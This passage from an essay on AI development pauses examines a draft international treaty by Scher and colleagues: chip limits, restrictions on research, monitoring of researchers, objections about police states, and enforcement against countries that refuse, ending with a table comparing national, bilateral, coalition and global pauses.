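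Visa bans by member countries appear among the penalties for countries that carry on with forbidden work. These bans could backfire if they covered engineers, because an engineer who can't get a visa has more reason to stay at the forbidden laboratory. Members might do better to invite such engineers. The United States did something similar in 1992, when Congress offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union who had worked on weapons and other advanced technology.

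Exit controls could also return if a few capable countries stayed out of the pause. Peter Barnett, a co-author of the draft, warns in his own paper that governments would struggle to track researchers who moved to states that refused to cooperate. If such a state had few chips, the moves would do little harm. If it had many chips, the members would face Ball's question about passports again, though for one or two destinations instead of most of the world.

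### Why the draft restricts research

Better algorithms would weaken the 16-chip limit. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing power needed to train an equally capable model falls threefold each year. At that rate, inspectors would have to lower the limit to about one chip after two and a half years to keep the same protection (16 ÷ 3²·⁵ ≈ 1). If the trend continued, home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they would restrict the research that makes training more efficient.

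Progress can also come in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Inspectors might have no warning of another invention of that size. Somebody might also find a route to superintelligence that needs far fewer chips than today's methods.

The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on the design and manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and allow the rest under supervision. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

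How long the chip limit lasts depends on how much research slows. If progress fell to a tenth of its old pace, in line with the top of Scher's guess about research effort, the 16-chip limit would take about 25 years to shrink to one chip. Progress would probably slow less than that, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas and use AI to help them. At a third of the old pace, the limit would last seven or eight years.

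Whether a pause needs research restrictions depends more on its length than on the number of countries in it. Peter Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. A six-month national pause could work without them, but a five-year bilateral pause would need them. A global pause would need them mainly because it is the only kind likely to last for decades.

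A research restriction would in one respect intrude on an engineer more than any control on travel. An assistance rule stops her from working for a laboratory abroad, while a research restriction would also stop her from working out a better training method at home and publishing it. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a companion page to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that governments could enforce such a restriction by requiring an export licence to publish or share this work.

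In the United States this would mean ending the exemption for published research, but the First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to block a publication in advance. In the best-known test, in 1979, the government sued *The Progressive* to stop the magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked the article for about six months. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law the government had relied on was constitutional. A ban on publishing training methods would face a similar challenge, and the government would have to persuade judges that a mathematical idea is as dangerous as a bomb design.

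### Watching the researchers

Each member would also want to know that the others were obeying the research ban. Scher lists 28 measures that could help, but does not decide which research to ban. He says some are not ready to use and others may turn out to be undesirable.

Under the draft agreement, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or now do similar work. An official from the researcher's own country might attend to prevent misconduct. If 30,000 people had one interview a year and each interviewer could do 180, about 170 interviewers would be enough. The draft also suggests monitoring where these people work. A skilled liar could still pass an interview, and Scher notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

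Whistleblowers are probably a better source of information about secret projects, because anyone working on one could report it. Scher takes the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model. It pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government that hid a project would be unlikely to pay a fine, so the states in a pause would need a separate fund for rewards.

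Former AI laboratories, and organisations whose permitted work resembles banned research, could have full-time auditors on site. The American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at power plants since 1978. Inspectors could also oversee monitoring software on researchers' work devices. Many employers already use such software, but outside inspectors do not normally see what it records. To protect privacy, an automated system could search the records for signs of banned research and flag only those for human review. Under stricter versions, researchers would work in secure rooms without their own phones.

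These measures work best on organisations that have declared themselves. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because people can test many research ideas on a few chips. However, a secret group that found a better method would still want large machines to make full use of it. If inspectors reviewed the training code on every monitored cluster, they could spot methods that nobody had published or approved.

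Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use some of these measures for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. Well-meaning officials could also damage permitted research by applying the rules badly. He thinks whistleblower programmes carry little of this risk, while some other measures would need extremely careful design.

The draft agreement could enable repression, because Chinese officials could question researchers in other countries, including people who had left China for political reasons. A French official in the room might prevent threats, but the technical body must pass everything it learns to the US and Chinese governments, which could include where an emigrant works and what she works on. A member country could reduce the danger by having its own officials conduct the interviews, but the Chinese government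 would then have to trust their reports.

An exit list would cover a few thousand people at most and would matter mainly to those who wanted to travel. Research monitoring could cover tens of thousands of people in dozens of countries, whether or not they went abroad. Most people being monitored would lose much less than someone on an exit list, because they could still live where they wanted and take any job outside restricted research. The burden would be small if monitoring meant one interview a year, but larger if it meant permanent software on a scientist's computer.

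Monitoring would have to go further if AI could do the research itself. According to Peter Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run it afterwards. Inspectors would then have to screen what people asked their models to do and look for much smaller clusters. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they did not think existing models could obviously speed up frontier research much. If a pause starts after models can do that, inspectors will have to monitor more people, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept in *If Anyone Builds It* that plans for a later start restrict personal freedom more.

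### Matthew Barnett's objection

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that a pause lasting decades would probably require a global police state. (He is not Peter Barnett of MIRI.) He compared the problem to tax havens. Most governments would like to tax capital properly, but some keep taxes low to attract it. A country that developed advanced AI while the others waited could gain far more than any tax haven does, so he expected some government to break the pause unless a very strong international authority, probably a world government, prevented it. Creating that authority might require wars against countries that didn't want to join.

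He also points out that the price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. If a worldwide ban made chips eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress in hardware would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. Better algorithms cut costs even faster, and they often come from small groups that share their ideas openly. To keep the pause going, governments would eventually have to police what people wrote and what they did with cheap computers. He fears that the damage would outlast the pause, just as differences in political culture between eastern and western Germany have outlasted the communist state.

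He is not certain of this, and he agrees that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state if it were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the evidence fell well short of showing that it was.

Scher and colleagues answer the argument about cost by proposing restrictions on research into algorithms and chips. If that worked, inspectors could concentrate on large clusters and leave home computers alone. The comparison with tax havens is also imperfect, because a tax haven needs little more than favourable laws and some banks, while a country that broke away from a pause would need chips from a handful of suppliers. But both answers weaken with time. If some research got past the ban for thirty years, governments would face the choice Matthew Barnett predicts, between monitoring ordinary computers and ending the pause.

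Scher and colleagues respond directly to the fear of dictatorship. They concede that governments could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and the tracking of researchers, but they think the present course is much more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. Those people could gain unrivalled economic and military power and keep it permanently. Scher and colleagues would limit the risk from the agreement they propose by defining its powers narrowly, making the use of those powers transparent and sharing control between countries.

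This reply is most persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its owners will be able to control it. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could control it, and their main fear is extinction. If superintelligence is fifty years away, a pause could create dangerous powers long before it prevented any dictatorship. Matthew Barnett also expected most advanced AI to behave well by default, and governments to regulate it without a pause. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely disaster is if work continues, which the design of a treaty cannot settle.

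The draft's arrangements for sharing control are also weak. Two governments would set the rules for every other member, and a researcher who believed that inspectors had mistreated her would have no international court to hear her complaint. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can act quickly, but its members could add such a court without slowing decisions about chips or training limits.

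### Countries that refuse

Under the draft, members would refuse nearly all sales of AI chips, and of the machines that make them, to countries that stayed out. Members would also need the technical body's permission to sell outsiders ordinary chips made with a 28-nanometre process or a finer one, which include the main processors in modern phones and laptops. If applied strictly, this rule would be a far heavier penalty than the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade in refrigerators. Outsiders could still rent computing power in member countries under supervision, so a hospital in a non-member country could keep using existing AI models.

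If a country went ahead with forbidden work, members would try trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or if there was no time for them, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The member would have to publish its reasons, keep the force proportionate and stop once the danger had passed. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

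The legal basis for such attacks is doubtful. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model isn't one. Many lawyers accept force against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept it against a danger that may take years to develop. Members could agree among themselves to allow it, but their agreement wouldn't bind a country that never signed.

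Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's nuclear programme, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither country had nuclear weapons. A threat to bomb data centres would be much less believable against Russia, India or Israel, which do have them, and an American attack on China could start a nuclear war. Air strikes could destroy a large data centre fairly easily, but not copies of a model already stored elsewhere.

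Peter Barnett worries that leaders might be unwilling to commit to using force, which would weaken the deterrent. But he also thinks that governments frightened enough to stop their own AI work would probably be frightened enough to act against others. This is plausible for sanctions, but a president who had closed laboratories at home might still hesitate to risk a war over satellite pictures of a building that could be an aluminium smelter, which uses about as much electricity as a large data centre.

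Inspections could prevent some of these mistakes, but the draft requires the council's consensus for a surprise inspection, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it, although no country has ever requested one.

A country that joined would also find it hard to leave. It would have to give twelve months' notice, three times as long as Finke proposes, and then hand over or disable its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Members could still attack it if it later began forbidden work. These terms might deter a small country from leaving, but nobody could force the United States or China to hand over its chips. The terms might also discourage countries such as South Korea and the Netherlands, whose chip industries are among their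 most valuable, from joining.

A global pause would therefore replace some of the pressure on a country's own citizens with pressure on other countries. Someone who objects to stopping a few hundred engineers from leaving the country might object even more to bombing a data centre abroad. The members could avoid that choice if the countries that stayed out had too few chips to matter, as Ball suggested with Vanuatu. A coalition of the chip suppliers and the most likely hosts could achieve much of this for a few years, as long as training still needed large clusters.

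### The four kinds of pause compared

In the table, the coalition is the dozen or so governments that could control the supply of chips and the most suitable sites. The durations of the national and bilateral pauses are based on the rough estimates and models described earlier. No comparable estimates exist for the other two pauses, so their durations are much less certain.

| | National | Bilateral | Coalition | Global |
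|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | About 6 to 12 months | A few months to about two years; longer with cheap inspections or a freeze on chips | Perhaps several years, if few chips are outside it | Possibly decades, if research stays restricted |
| Controls on money | Reports of large AI investments abroad; a ban only if it is ready at the start | Ban on funding work above the limit in all third countries | The same ban, for the few capable countries outside | Ban on funding prohibited research |
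| Controls on people | Assistance rule | Assistance rule; pressure for exit controls if the pause has no fixed end | Assistance rule for fewer destinations; research restrictions if it lasts for years | Research restrictions in every member country; little need for exit controls |
| Monitoring | The country's own companies and data centres | Data centres in both countries, with inspectors from the other side | Members' data centres, chip factories and chip sales to outsiders | Chips worldwide and perhaps tens of thousands of researchers |
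| Enforcement | The country's own courts | Each country's courts, and the threat that the other will restart | Members' courts, and loss of chips and trade for outsiders | Courts in every member country; sanctions and possibly force against countries that refuse |
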